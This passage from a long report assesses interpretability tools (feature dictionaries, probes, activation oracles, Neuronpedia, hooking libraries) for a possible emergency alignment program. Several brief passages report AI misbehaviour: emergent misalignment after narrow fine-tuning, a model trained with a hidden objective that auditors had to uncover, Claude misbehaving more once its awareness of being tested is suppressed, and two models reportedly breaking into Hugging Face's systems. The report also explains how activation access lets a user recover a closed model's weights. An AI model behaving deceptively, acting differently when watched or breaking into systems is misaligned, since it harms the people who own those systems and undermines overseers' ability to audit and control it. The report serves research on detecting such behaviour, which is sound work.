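parameters. A graph of a trillion-parameter model's reasoning would probably have to cover thousands of tokens, and researchers don't yet have a tested way to simplify one of that length.

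## How useful have the released dictionaries proved?

A well-funded program could probably train dictionaries for a trillion-parameter model, but that would be worthwhile only if the dictionaries revealed things that cheaper methods miss. Since January 2025, researchers have compared the released dictionaries with simpler methods on practical tasks, and the simpler methods have usually won. Dictionaries have done better at suggesting what to look for in a model than at detecting something researchers can already describe.

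### Steering and detecting concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma Scope dictionaries on two layers each of the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, it took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's feature labels and used GPT-4o mini to write texts containing each concept.

In the detection task, each method had to tell these texts from others, including some that used a related word in a different sense. The score is the chance that the method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing earns 0.5. In the steering task, each method tried to make the model work the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rated every answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$), and AxBench combined the ratings as

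$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a combined score of 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the combined score zero, so a model that only repeats the concept's name scores zero.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (light fine-tuning) | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Dictionary feature with that label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
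| Dictionary feature chosen with examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not tested |

Difference in means takes the average activation on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, learns one direction per concept for both tasks at once.

The detection scores suggest that labels were much of the problem. When Wu and colleagues chose each feature using example texts instead of its label, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionaries usually contained a feature that tracked the concept. But counting words scored 0.914, so the test was too easy to separate the better methods.

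Choosing features this way didn't help with steering, possibly because a direction can separate two sets of texts without being one the model uses to generate text. The linear probe, for example, was among the best detectors but one of the worst at steering.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied that AxBench had used poorly labeled features. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their posts by topic, to relabel Gemma Scope features for Gemma 2 9B. A feature that fired often in posts tagged "baseball" and rarely elsewhere got that label. After dropping rare tags and features with little effect on the model's output, they kept the 50 best matches for each forum and layer. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature.

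On several forums, the relabeled features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but less well than prompting. A random sample of features with their Neuronpedia labels steered about as badly as Wu and colleagues had found, so the improvement came from the choice of features and labels.

The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks, because Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench instead of rerunning LoRA on their own concepts. Prompting, which they did rerun, also scored higher on the new labels, probably because those labels were simpler. Jørgensen and Hansen used the best-matching features from a large dictionary, so someone who needs to steer a particular concept may not find a feature that works as well.

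Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and think it is more useful in research than in products. Steering with a feature lets a researcher check whether its label is right, which prompting can't do. An alignment program could reasonably use dictionaries for that purpose, even though prompting controls the model better.

### Classifying text with features

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether probes work better on dictionary features than on a model's own activations. They collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page or whether one sentence followed logically from another. They used Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main tests with Llama Scope.

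For each dataset, they found the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on those. They compared this probe with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network. They chose the best method for each dataset on separate validation data, because choosing by test score would favor whichever side had more methods to try. They did this once with the dictionary probes available and once without.

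With plenty of balanced data, a dictionary probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, and including dictionary probes among the candidates slightly lowered the average test score. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected dictionaries to help more when data was scarce, unbalanced or mislabeled, but they found no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions.

Dictionary probes also did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with a score of 0.99, on the same scale as AxBench's. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the texts into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the feature didn't fire on the French phrase. A program that relied on a "deception" feature would have to check whether it missed deception in other languages or in code.

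Several early results favoring dictionaries weakened when the researchers improved the alternatives. Probes that used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text beat ordinary last-token methods on 19.6% of 60 datasets. When the ordinary methods could also draw on the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7%. A feature for ungrammatical text exposed wrong labels in a well-known grammar dataset, but logistic regression found them too. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team's later summary, describes the results as "substantially more negative" than those in its earlier post.

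The Google DeepMind team behind Gemma Scope reached a similar conclusion in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested how well SAEs could detect harmful intent in user prompts that differed from the training examples. SAEs did worse than linear probes, which worked very well and took little compute. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority, though Google still released Gemma Scope 2 that December.

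### Detecting known concepts and finding new ones

Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, objected that probing tests say little about whether a dictionary describes a model well. In his view, even a perfect dictionary might not produce better probes. Another participant in the same online discussion gave a mathematical reason. If we ignore the thresholds that switch features off, a probe on $k$ features computes

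$$v^\top W_k\,x$$

where $W_k$ holds the encoder rows of those features and $v$ holds the probe's weights. An ordinary linear probe computes $w^\top x$ and can choose any $w$, including $W_k^\top v$. The dictionary can therefore only narrow the choice. In Gemma 2 9B, it replaces 3,584 adjustable weights with 16 or 128. This helps if it rules out misleading patterns, and hurts if it rules out the right one.

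A member of the DeepMind team answered that if harmful intent is a real concept in the model, a good dictionary should at least perform nearly as well as a linear probe. The large gap suggested to him that either the model didn't use the concept or the dictionary had failed to find it. He also said the team had weighed several failed applications together, along with known faults in the dictionaries, such as missing features.

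Marks thinks dictionaries are most promising when researchers can't collect data that isolates what they want to detect. For example, a model's answers might be based on its own beliefs or on its predictions of what people will believe. Both mechanisms usually produce the same answers, so labeled examples can't easily separate them. If researchers could recognize the two mechanisms among the model's features, they could remove one without needing examples where the answers differ.

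Researchers tried a simpler version with a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies. In the training data, gender and profession always went together, so the classifier learned to use gender. The researchers read its features and removed those about gender, which made it rely more on profession. Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too. He concludes that the task was easier than expected, but still thinks the approach could work where no such shortcut exists.

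The best evidence that feature dictionaries help with discovery comes from closed models. In June 2025, OpenAI researchers studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on bad answers in one narrow area starts to behave badly in many others. They compared GPT-4o's feature values before and after such training and found that a feature for morally questionable characters had become more active, without having to guess in advance that a fictional character type was involved. Strengthening the feature made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned model behave better.

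Auditors have also used dictionaries. Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked teams to find it, and SAE features helped one team succeed. Marks, who worked on the exercise, says that searching the training data by meaning also worked well. In its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, Anthropic looked for features that had grown stronger during training. Some represented fake or suspicious situations. Suppressing the model's awareness of being tested made it misbehave somewhat more often.

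These cases used private dictionaries, so they are better evidence for the method than for the released suites. They also don't show that finding surprising things takes less effort with dictionaries than with other approaches, such as interviewing the model or reading its outputs. An emergency program could settle this by planting hidden behaviors in several models and giving different tools to different teams.

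### Features that depend on the training run

Discovery also depends on which features a dictionary happens to contain. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of dictionaries on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights.

The researchers paired the features of the two dictionaries one-to-one, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once with the encoder vectors and once with the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times and both similarities were at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

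In a 160-million-parameter model, two dictionaries of about 32,000 features each shared 42% of their features. In Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of about 131,000 features each shared 30%. By this measure, the Llama pair contained about 223,000 distinct features, 70% more than either dictionary alone.

Adding training runs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine dictionaries for the smaller model, about 35% of the features in any one of them still had no match in the other eight. Many of these weren't noise. For example, one fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation predicted its activity well.

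A model may represent deception even if its dictionary has no feature for it. Some researchers had hoped to list every feature in a model and check that none was dangerous, a plan known as enumerative safety. Paulo and Belrose's results make this look unrealistic with current dictionaries. Features that fire often were more likely to appear in every training run, but features relevant to sabotage may fire rarely.

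The percentages depend on how the dictionaries were trained. Wider dictionaries shared fewer features, while longer training increased the overlap. The older L1 penalty gave more stable features than TopK. This agrees with Delisle and Tan's results, which also varied a lot between models.

Paulo and Belrose trained their own dictionaries, but they learned from DeepMind that every dictionary in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. The shared seed may make features in different layers look more alike than they otherwise would. It also means that outsiders can't measure the suite's stability without training more dictionaries. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces (2026)* considers the more hopeful possibility that separate runs find the same small regions of activation space but divide them into features differently. If so, monitoring a group of related features would be safer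 than monitoring one.

### Whether newer dictionaries are better

Most of these tests used dictionaries from 2024, whose faults developers have since tried to fix. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared seven types of dictionary on eight measures, from reconstruction to removing unwanted knowledge. They trained more than 200 dictionaries for two small models and also scored Gemma Scope.

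One of the measures concerns feature absorption, in which a general feature doesn't fire when a more specific one does. For example, a feature for words starting with S might fire on 95% of them and miss the rest for no obvious reason. A monitor based on a general "deception" feature could miss particular kinds of deception in the same way.

Matryoshka dictionaries had much less absorption and separated different concepts better, though they reconstructed activations slightly worse than the best alternatives. Making a dictionary wider generally improved its reconstruction and explanations, but it worsened absorption in types other than Matryoshka. A program that chose dictionaries by reconstruction alone would probably have picked the wrong type.

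It is less clear that the benchmark can guide smaller decisions. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the measures now in SAEBench, which he had helped create. He scored one Gemma Scope dictionary five times with different random seeds. Any variation had to come from the test, because the dictionary stayed the same. If the scores have standard deviation $s$, the smallest reliable difference between two single runs is about

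$$2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

Targeted Probe Perturbation checks whether removing one concept's features leaves other concepts intact. At one common setting, its $s$ was 0.021, so two dictionaries would have to differ by 0.083, but the average score was only 0.094.

Chanin recommends dropping that measure and another, Spurious Correlation Removal. At some settings, both gave dictionaries lower scores the longer the dictionaries were trained. The most reliable of the six, a probing test built on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets, could detect differences of 0.008 but still had trouble distinguishing variants of the same type.

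Matryoshka's lead in SAEBench is less certain now, because it rested partly on the two discredited measures. Other measures also favored Matryoshka, including absorption, which Chanin didn't audit. The gains look smaller on practical tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight types of sparse autoencoder published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found that newer types did only slightly better at probing, a trend that could have been due to chance.

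### The methods that have gained ground

Linear probes are the simplest alternative. A probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and turns it into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top x + b)}}$$

Detecting one concept in Gemma 2 9B with a single learned direction takes 3,585 parameters, compared with about 117 million for the model's smallest Gemma Scope dictionaries. But someone has to name the concept first and supply examples. Wu and colleagues used a language model to generate examples for less than $0.00006 each and trained on 144 per concept, so examples for 16,000 concepts would cost at most about $140. They have released dictionaries of this size for the Gemma 2 models, with one difference-in-means or ReFT-r1 direction per concept.

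An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language, without separate training for each concept. Adam Karvonen, who co-led SAEBench, and his colleagues introduced the name in December 2025. They insert the saved activations at placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt and add a question, such as whether the model is hiding something. They train the oracle on many tasks with known answers, then ask it new questions. The team released oracles for several open-weight models, including Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.3 70B. An oracle's answer can be a plausible guess, so researchers have to confirm anything important by other means.

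Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, remove the question as well. According to Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, they build on earlier work by Karvonen and others but learn mostly without labeled answers. One model, the verbalizer, translates an activation into text. A second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone:

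$$x \;\rightarrow\; \text{text} \;\rightarrow\; \hat{x}$$

The closer $\hat{x}$ is to $x$, the better the text captures the activation. This method resembles an SAE with sentences in place of sparse features, and it has a similar weakness. A good reconstruction shows that the text carries information about the activation, but some statements in the text can still be false. Lin and Chanin warn that these autoencoders sometimes produce made-up statements, and they ask for tests that developers can't easily game.

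Anthropic has published a library for training natural language autoencoders, and Neuronpedia hosts two that Anthropic trained, one for layer 41 of Gemma 3 27B and one for layer 53 of Llama 3.3 70B. By default, each user can request explanations for up to 1,920 tokens an hour. At that rate, explaining every token in a 20,000-token reasoning transcript would take more than ten hours.

The Jacobian lens, which Neuronpedia introduced in July 2026, doesn't depend on a feature dictionary either. An older method, the logit lens, multiplies an intermediate activation by the token-score matrix $W_U$ and skips the later layers, as Neuronpedia's lists of promoted tokens do. A Jacobian can account for those layers approximately. It is a table $J$ of how much each number in the model's final vector changes when each number in the intermediate activation changes slightly. Leaving out the final normalization,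 a lens built on it estimates

$$\text{token scores} \approx W_U\,J\,x$$

Suppose the activation is $(1, 0)$ and the later layers add twice the first coordinate to the second. Then $Jx = (1, 2)$. If the score for "Paris" depends only on the second coordinate, the logit lens gives it 0 and the Jacobian version gives it 2. The Jacobian estimate is less reliable where the later layers are strongly nonlinear. A list of tokens also poorly describes an idea that takes a sentence to express.

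The matrix comes from backward passes through the model. A team could average it over many texts and save the result. For one layer of Gemma 3 27B, the saved matrix would contain about 29 million numbers, a sixth as many as the smallest dictionary for that layer. Lin has demonstrated the lens on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which none of the five large dictionary suites covers.

### What has lasted on Neuronpedia

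These changes in method suggest that stored dictionaries lose their value over time, so infrastructure money is better spent on software for accessing a model's activations and hosting results, which remains useful. Neuronpedia is a partial test of this, since it moved from neurons to SAE research in 2024 and has since added other methods.

| Announced | Additions to Neuronpedia |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Matryoshka dictionaries |
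| June 2025 | Attribution graphs |
| November 2025 | Temporal feature analysis, dictionaries for Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-20b |
| January 2026 | Gemma Scope 2, Assistant Axis |
| April 2026 | Attribution graphs that include attention |
| May 2026 | Natural language autoencoders, eight more dictionaries |
| June 2026 | HeadVis, for browsing over 36,000 attention heads in 37 models |
| July 2026 | Jacobian lens |
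| October 2026 | J++, an improved Jacobian lens |

The hosting site kept its users, API and public exports while the methods changed, although its developers had to build a new interface for most additions.

The need for model access has also lasted better than any particular library, but the operations required have changed. Probes, oracles and natural language autoencoders all start from saved activations, which ordinary hooks can supply. Computing a Jacobian also requires backward passes, which inference engines aren't built to run. Neuronpedia wrote its own engine in 2026.

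Stored dictionaries have kept more value than the rule predicts. Jørgensen and Hansen and Chanin both based experiments on Gemma Scope in 2026, almost two years after its release. Neuronpedia was still adding dictionaries in June 2026, a month after it introduced natural language autoencoders. The new methods can make old dictionaries more useful. Lin and Chanin gave SAE feature vectors to Gemma's verbalizer and got reasonable labels for some of them, though they stress that the experiment was informal and that they don't know why it works.

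Stored dictionaries lose value mainly when researchers move to new models. The newer probes, oracles and natural language autoencoders have the same limitation, because each fits only one model. An emergency program should therefore expect to retrain its tools for each new model, and would gain more from a fast way to collect activations and train on them than from a large stock of finished dictionaries.

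## Could the tools be used on a laboratory's closed models?

The companies with the most capable models keep the weights private, so an emergency program would probably have to collect activations and train its tools inside those companies. The program could bring the open software and people who know how to use it, but the released dictionaries would be of little use there.

### What carries over

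Circuit tracing has already worked on a closed model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used it to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model. The circuit-tracer tool, released two months later, draws the same kind of graph for open-weight models. For Gemma 2 2B, Anthropic used transcoders that Google had trained. The method is the same, but each model needs its own transcoders.

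A feature number identifies a feature only within its own dictionary. For example, feature 5943 in layer 21 promotes city names in Gemma 2 2B, but a closed model may represent cities in a different direction, at a different layer, or with several features. The feature's explanation, steering strength and place in the Dallas graph don't transfer either. A laboratory could try converting an open model's dictionary with Chen and colleagues' method, but only as a starting point for training.

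Training code, prompts for automatic explanations and methods for scoring those explanations all carry over to closed models, as do engineers' skills. An engineer who learned activation patching on GPT-2 can do it on a closed model once someone has added usable hook points.

### Attaching each library to a private model

nnsight is the easiest to attach, provided the model is a PyTorch module. NNsight wraps any such module and makes everything inside it available for tracing:

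```python
from nnsight import NNsight

model = NNsight(private_model)

with model.trace(tokens):
    saved = model.decoder.layers[40].output.save()
```

The names after `model` are whatever the company's engineers called those parts, so a team with several private models would want a layer like nnterp to standardize the names.

TransformerLens takes more work. In his Manifund funding proposal for TransformerBridge, Meyer said it would load any PyTorch module after the user configured one file, which would help research in "closed environments" without models from Hugging Face. The released version, however, is built around Hugging Face's model classes. A laboratory would need a version of its model in that style, plus an adapter. It could then load the weights from a local folder and pass the model to the bridge. Writing the adapter might take days. If the laboratory's own code is organized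 differently, the Hugging Face-style version would be a second implementation, and engineers would have to compare its activations with the original's.

SAELens doesn't need access to the model. The company can collect activations with its own code, save them, and use SAELens to train dictionaries from the files.

For shared experiments, the company would run its own copy of the NDIF server. The researcher's computer would still need the model's structure, though not its weights. This is harmless when the researcher is an employee, but outside researchers would learn the number of layers, their width and how they connect, which companies often keep secret.

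Lin explains that users can also host Neuronpedia privately on their own hardware, with their own model and dictionaries. Its parts run separately, so a company could keep the website and replace the inference server with its own, as long as the new server follows Neuronpedia's published format for requests and replies. The website would then never handle the weights. The company would probably also want its own model to write the feature explanations, because using another company's model would mean sending that company the texts on which each feature fires.

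When Lin released the code, he expected his team to keep doing most of the work on new collaborations until the documentation improved. A laboratory that couldn't show outsiders its model would find it harder to use the team's help.

### JAX models and custom engines

Neither nnsight nor TransformerLens can attach to a model written in JAX, Google's framework for numerical computing. Both tools use hooks that attach to the objects making up a PyTorch model, whereas JAX code consists mainly of functions. To compile a function, JAX runs its Python code once with placeholders instead of numbers and records the operations. A hook in that code would save only a placeholder. Later runs skip the Python code, including the hook, as CUDA graphs do in PyTorch engines.

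Google DeepMind's *Mishax* is a small public library that helps with this. One part runs another library's code with changes to its source, so a researcher can insert probes anywhere in a model without the team having to maintain its own modified copy of the model code. The other part presents a forward pass as an ordinary-looking Python loop. Each step gives the researcher one internal value to read or replace before the model continues.

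Google DeepMind's public repository for Mishax has no numbered releases. In the latest listing in a software directory, the code had not changed for several months and had no open issues, so the library may be finished. A laboratory using it would still have to be ready to repair it after changes to JAX.

*IRTK*, a toolkit inspired by TransformerLens, offers more than 170 analysis modules for JAX. According to its description, Anthropic's Opus model "initially vibe-coded" it, and users' results may vary. IRTK builds its models with Equinox, one of several JAX libraries for defining neural networks, so a company that used a different library would have to translate its model into Equinox.

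A laboratory with a JAX model has two other options:

- It can save activations as plain arrays and use them in PyTorch. This is enough to train SAEs and probes with the open tools, but interventions have to happen in the running model.
- It can translate the whole model into PyTorch, which makes all the libraries available. This brings back the main risk of HookedTransformer, that researchers study a slightly incorrect copy.

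If a company has its own PyTorch inference engine, its model consists of PyTorch modules, but merged batches and split layers make ordinary hooks unreliable. The open plugins for vLLM won't work with the engine, so the company's engineers would have to add capture points themselves, as Goodfire did in SGLang.

### Garcon and Transformer Debugger

Anthropic described Garcon, its internal tool for this job, in December 2021 (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A researcher gives Garcon the location of a model, and it works out the configuration and the number of GPUs and starts a server. The researcher then attaches Python functions to named points in the model from a notebook or script. The server runs one process per GPU, sends each request to all of them, and gathers the results.

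Functions can summarize activations on the server, which greatly reduces the amount of data sent. Suppose a researcher wants the ten strongest activations of each neuron in a layer of 16,384 neurons, over a billion tokens. Sending every activation at two bytes each would take about 33 terabytes. If the server sends only the ten strongest per neuron, with their positions, the total is about 2 megabytes.

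Elhage and colleagues report that Garcon took around 1,000 lines of code and that Anthropic used it for essentially all its interpretability work. This suggests that a laboratory can quickly build its own tool for accessing its models, but Garcon relied heavily on Anthropic's existing software for running models across many machines. Anthropic published the design but not the code, which was "very tied" to its own models and infrastructure. The description is almost five years old, so it is weak evidence about what Anthropic uses now.

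OpenAI released the code for Transformer Debugger, which its Superalignment team built to investigate specific behaviors of small language models. According to the March 2024 announcement, *Transformer Debugger*, a user can ask why a model chose one token over another, see which neurons, attention heads and SAE features contributed, and intervene on them without writing code. InfoQ (2024) reports that the release included a simple library for running GPT-2 models and their autoencoders. The code repository, *transformer-debugger*, had 9 open issues in spring 2025, and nobody had changed the code since 4 June 2024. An emergency program could borrow ideas from the tool but shouldn't expect support.

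Anthropic and Google DeepMind now publish much of their interpretability work on open models through Neuronpedia, including Google's dictionaries and Anthropic's natural language autoencoders. Outsiders can't run Claude or Gemini, so a company that wants others to build on its methods has to demonstrate them on open models, even if it uses quite different software on its own. The clearest public evidence of internal use is the companies' research on their own models, such as the Haiku graphs and the audits of Claude, but this research doesn't show how much code the private and public tools share.

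### Licences and ownership

Licences shouldn't prevent a company from using the code. TransformerLens, SAELens, Neuronpedia and Transformer Debugger use the MIT licence, and Mishax uses Apache 2.0. Both licences let a company modify the code and keep its changes private. It has to include the original notices if it distributes copies.

A feature dictionary and its model can have different licences, so users need to check both, as with Gemma Scope and Gemma 2. Llama Scope's Apache 2.0 licence doesn't replace Meta's licence for Llama 3.1.

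New dictionaries for a closed model would need an agreement about ownership. If government researchers trained one inside a company, the company would have good reasons to restrict it. The encoder's size reveals the width of the residual stream, a full suite reveals the number of layers, and the example texts for each feature may come from private training data. To compare features across several companies' models, a program would have to negotiate access before training the dictionaries.

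### Protecting the weights

Interpretability requires the kind of access to a model's internals that a company's security team normally tries to prevent. Garcon sent researchers' Python functions to the server using the cloudpickle package, so anyone who could connect to the server could run any code there. It also had a command for downloading the model's parameters. Elhage and colleagues describe several users sharing one server, although Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues wrote that each user needed a separate copy of the model. This setup is reasonable among trusted colleagues but riskier in a program with hundreds of new staff and outside partners.

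A server can limit users to approved operations, as the original NDIF design did. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues list access to model parameters as a feature of nnsight. This access is harmless for open-weight models, but a company would have to block it for a closed one.

Blocking parameter downloads isn't enough, because activations can also reveal weights. Suppose a researcher can read the input $x$ and the output $y = Wx$ of one weight matrix. If the inputs have $n$ numbers, the researcher collects $n$ independent inputs as the columns of a matrix $X$, and the matching outputs as the columns of $Y$. Then

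$$Y = WX \quad\Rightarrow\quad W = YX^{-1}$$

In a model as wide as Kimi K2, one text of about 7,168 tokens could supply enough inputs to recover the weights. Rounding would make the recovered weights approximate, but more text would reduce the error. A company could lower this risk by having its server compute the result and return only a summary, such as one number per prompt. It would also need to limit how much each user could download. These restrictions would rule out some experiments that researchers do freely on open models.

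AI agents make the problem harder. An emergency program would probably want them to run many of its experiments, so they would need to run code on the same servers as the weights. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face's data processing systems (Taha, 2026, *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*). A private server for agents would therefore need to resist attacks by the agents themselves.

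An attacker could also get in through an outside package. The publisher signatures on nnsight releases help guard against this, and PyPI lists a checksum (a short code computed from the contents) for every file. A company can record the checksum of a version it has reviewed and refuse any file that doesn't match. The ready-to-install nnsight files contain compiled code, which is hard to inspect, but the company can build the library from the source archive, which is only 793 kilobytes. Reviewing the packages that nnsight depends on, including PyTorch, would take far longer than reviewing nnsight itself.

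### Dependence on Hugging Face

Nearly all the open tools depend on Hugging Face. TransformerBridge, nnterp and ordinary nnsight use its model code, and SAELens downloads most released dictionaries from its site. A company blog post, noze's *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face*, notes that Hugging Face's library uses the site's address by default. Users can change the address or load files from a local folder, so a laboratory can copy what it needs and then disconnect its systems from the site.

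Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face on 3 September 2026 for $12.93 billion. In the announcement, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promised that Hugging Face would remain open to the whole AI ecosystem, host open-weight models from every developer, and support other companies' chips and clouds. According to Taha, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told CNBC that he and his co-founders would stay and run an "independently neutral platform" within Nvidia.

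These promises are public statements, and Huang, who made Nvidia's, resigned in November 2026. *What we know about Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim CEO* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Kress will lead the company until it names a permanent replacement. Delangue said in response to the resignation that Hugging Face would keep fighting for open-source AI "harder than ever", but Hugging Face gave no details about the state of the deal, according to *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (Mint, 2026).

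Nvidia hasn't completed its purchase of Hugging Face. It expects to close the deal in the first half of 2027, which would fall in the middle of a program that began now. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* cites two unnamed people who said the US Justice Department had asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI. Such inquiries are routine and may not lead to any action.

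Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) notes that buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia information about which datasets customers download. A program's downloads could similarly reveal which models and dictionaries it was studying. For a program with secrets, that is a more immediate concern than a closed site, which would be the worst outcome for open research.

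Making a private copy of the dictionaries would be easy. Gemma Scope 2 has more than a trillion parameters, so at four bytes each it takes up a little over 4 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. Replacing Hugging Face's model library would be harder. The program could keep using its current copy, but if the company stopped adding new open-weight models, someone else would have to write and test the code to support them.

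## Which parts could an emergency program adopt, and which would it rebuild?

A program that copies the open software onto its own servers still has to decide which parts to keep. Operation Warp Speed is a useful comparison because it delivered vaccines within a year, largely by using existing technology.

### What Operation Warp Speed reused and what it built

An mRNA vaccine carries instructions that make a person's cells produce a piece of a virus, so the immune system learns to recognize it. Early mRNA broke down quickly and provoked strong immune reactions. According to *Advances in molecular adjuvants for nucleic acid vaccines*, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed in 2005 that chemically modifying some of its building blocks (nucleosides) reduced those reactions. Tiny fat droplets called lipid nanoparticles carry the mRNA into cells. *Vaccines’ New Era-RNA Vaccine* dates the four-ingredient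 kind to 2001, and human trials of mRNA vaccines against rabies and influenza to 2013 and 2015.

Researchers had also worked out which piece of the virus to use. Coronaviruses enter cells with a spike protein that changes shape as they enter. While studying MERS, an earlier coronavirus, researchers found two small changes that hold the spike in its original shape and produce a stronger immune response. Corbett, Edwards and colleagues (2020) report in *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Design Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness* that they made the same two changes to the new virus's spike within 24 hours of the release of its genetic sequence on 10 January 2020. Production of Moderna's vaccine began within five days of the release, and the first human trial began 66 days after it.

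All of this happened before the US government announced Warp Speed on 15 May. The program's money went mainly to later steps, such as large trials, manufacturing and distribution. *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, says the program had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020. Companies were short of factories, supplies and trained staff. One plant waited 4 to 12 weeks for materials that used to arrive within a week, and officials asked the Defense Department to lend 16 people for quality control. By the end of January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of what they had promised to release by the end of March.

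The program had less to build for distribution. Moncef Slaoui, its chief scientist, said in the Milken Institute's *Conversations with Mike Milken* (2020) that his team expanded the network that already delivered 80 to 120 million vaccine doses a year. Covid tests had no such network, and setting up new routes to every pharmacy had proved very difficult.

The comparison with Operation Warp Speed is weakest on research. The Institute for Progress's *How to Reuse the Operation Warp Speed Model* points out that Warp Speed had a clear commercial goal and involved little new research. An alignment program would have to scale up its tools while still finding out which methods work.

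### What counts as a platform

Slaoui compared mRNA technology to a tape recorder and a new vaccine to a new tape, with 99% of the product staying the same. FDA's *Platform Technology Designation Program for Drug Development* (2024) sets out the more formal definition in US law. A platform technology must be well understood and reproducible, work in more than one product, and allow a standardized production process.

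An emergency program could adopt some interpretability software with small changes. When a new model comes out, TransformerLens needs a new adapter, but its code for saving and patching activations stays the same. SAELens needs activations of known width and some new settings. The program would have to rebuild feature dictionaries for a new model, because a finished dictionary fits only one place in one model.

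To start quickly, a program also needs software that its staff already know how to use. TransformerLens has an advantage because many researchers learned patching with it. If 200 new staff have already used a mediocre library, the program could adopt it faster than a better one that none of them know.

FDA designates a platform only after approving at least one product that uses it. No interpretability method has a comparable record of reliably finding deception in frontier models. Even with such a record, a program would still have a lot to test, because a platform predicts some things better than others. GAO notes that vaccines on the same platform may share safety effects but produce different immune responses. One company skipped new animal toxicology studies because it had done more than ten on the same platform, but it still had to test each vaccine in large human trials. Similarly,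 a program can be confident that a well-tested library returns correct activations, but it still needs to test each probe or dictionary on each model.

### The case for adopting and funding the shared tools

Decode Research, the organization behind Neuronpedia and SAELens, says in its fundraising appeal that it wants researchers, startups and AI companies to make their own copies of Neuronpedia, use the same data types and interfaces, and contribute improvements back.

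The best argument for this position is that when one team fixes an error in a shared library, such as a wrong activation, every other team can get the fix. If ten teams write their own libraries, each has to find its own errors, and their results may differ for reasons that have nothing to do with the models.

Market incentives and ordinary grants tend to underfund this kind of work. *Promoting versatile vaccine development for emerging pandemics* (Monrad, Sandbrink and Cherian, 2021) describes the same problem with vaccines. A funder who wants a vaccine for one disease counts only the value of that vaccine, although work on the platform also helps with later diseases. Similarly, a grant for one interpretability paper pays for results on one model, and rarely for making the code work on the next one.

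Decode is asking for money for its own projects, so its appeal is weak evidence that those projects deserve it. Its hope that companies will contribute back is less realistic for closed models, because useful changes may reveal how the model works. The argument is strongest for code and tests that work on any model.

### The case for rebuilding

The shared libraries grew out of research on models that fit on one machine, usually by people who trusted each other. A program working on trillion-parameter models with secret weights would have good reasons to replace parts of those libraries. The best evidence about which parts to replace comes from the three teams that built new tools for large models.

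The UK AI Security Institute wrote vLLM-Lens because other tools couldn't run the largest open-weight models, couldn't spread them over several machines, or were too slow. Its researchers also wanted quicker experiments on small models and a way to run probes on a model while questioning it during an audit. They put the code for splitting work across GPUs into one plugin so that research projects wouldn't each need their own.

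Goodfire needed to process tens of thousands of tokens per second for its Kimi K2 Thinking dictionary, and kept its changes to SGLang small. The same work later made steering easier to build.

Lin explains that standard vLLM gives access only to the residual stream, and that interp-engine's extra speed lets Neuronpedia raise the usage limits on its public website and host larger models. Lin describes interp-engine as built from scratch, but it still uses vLLM to run the model by default.

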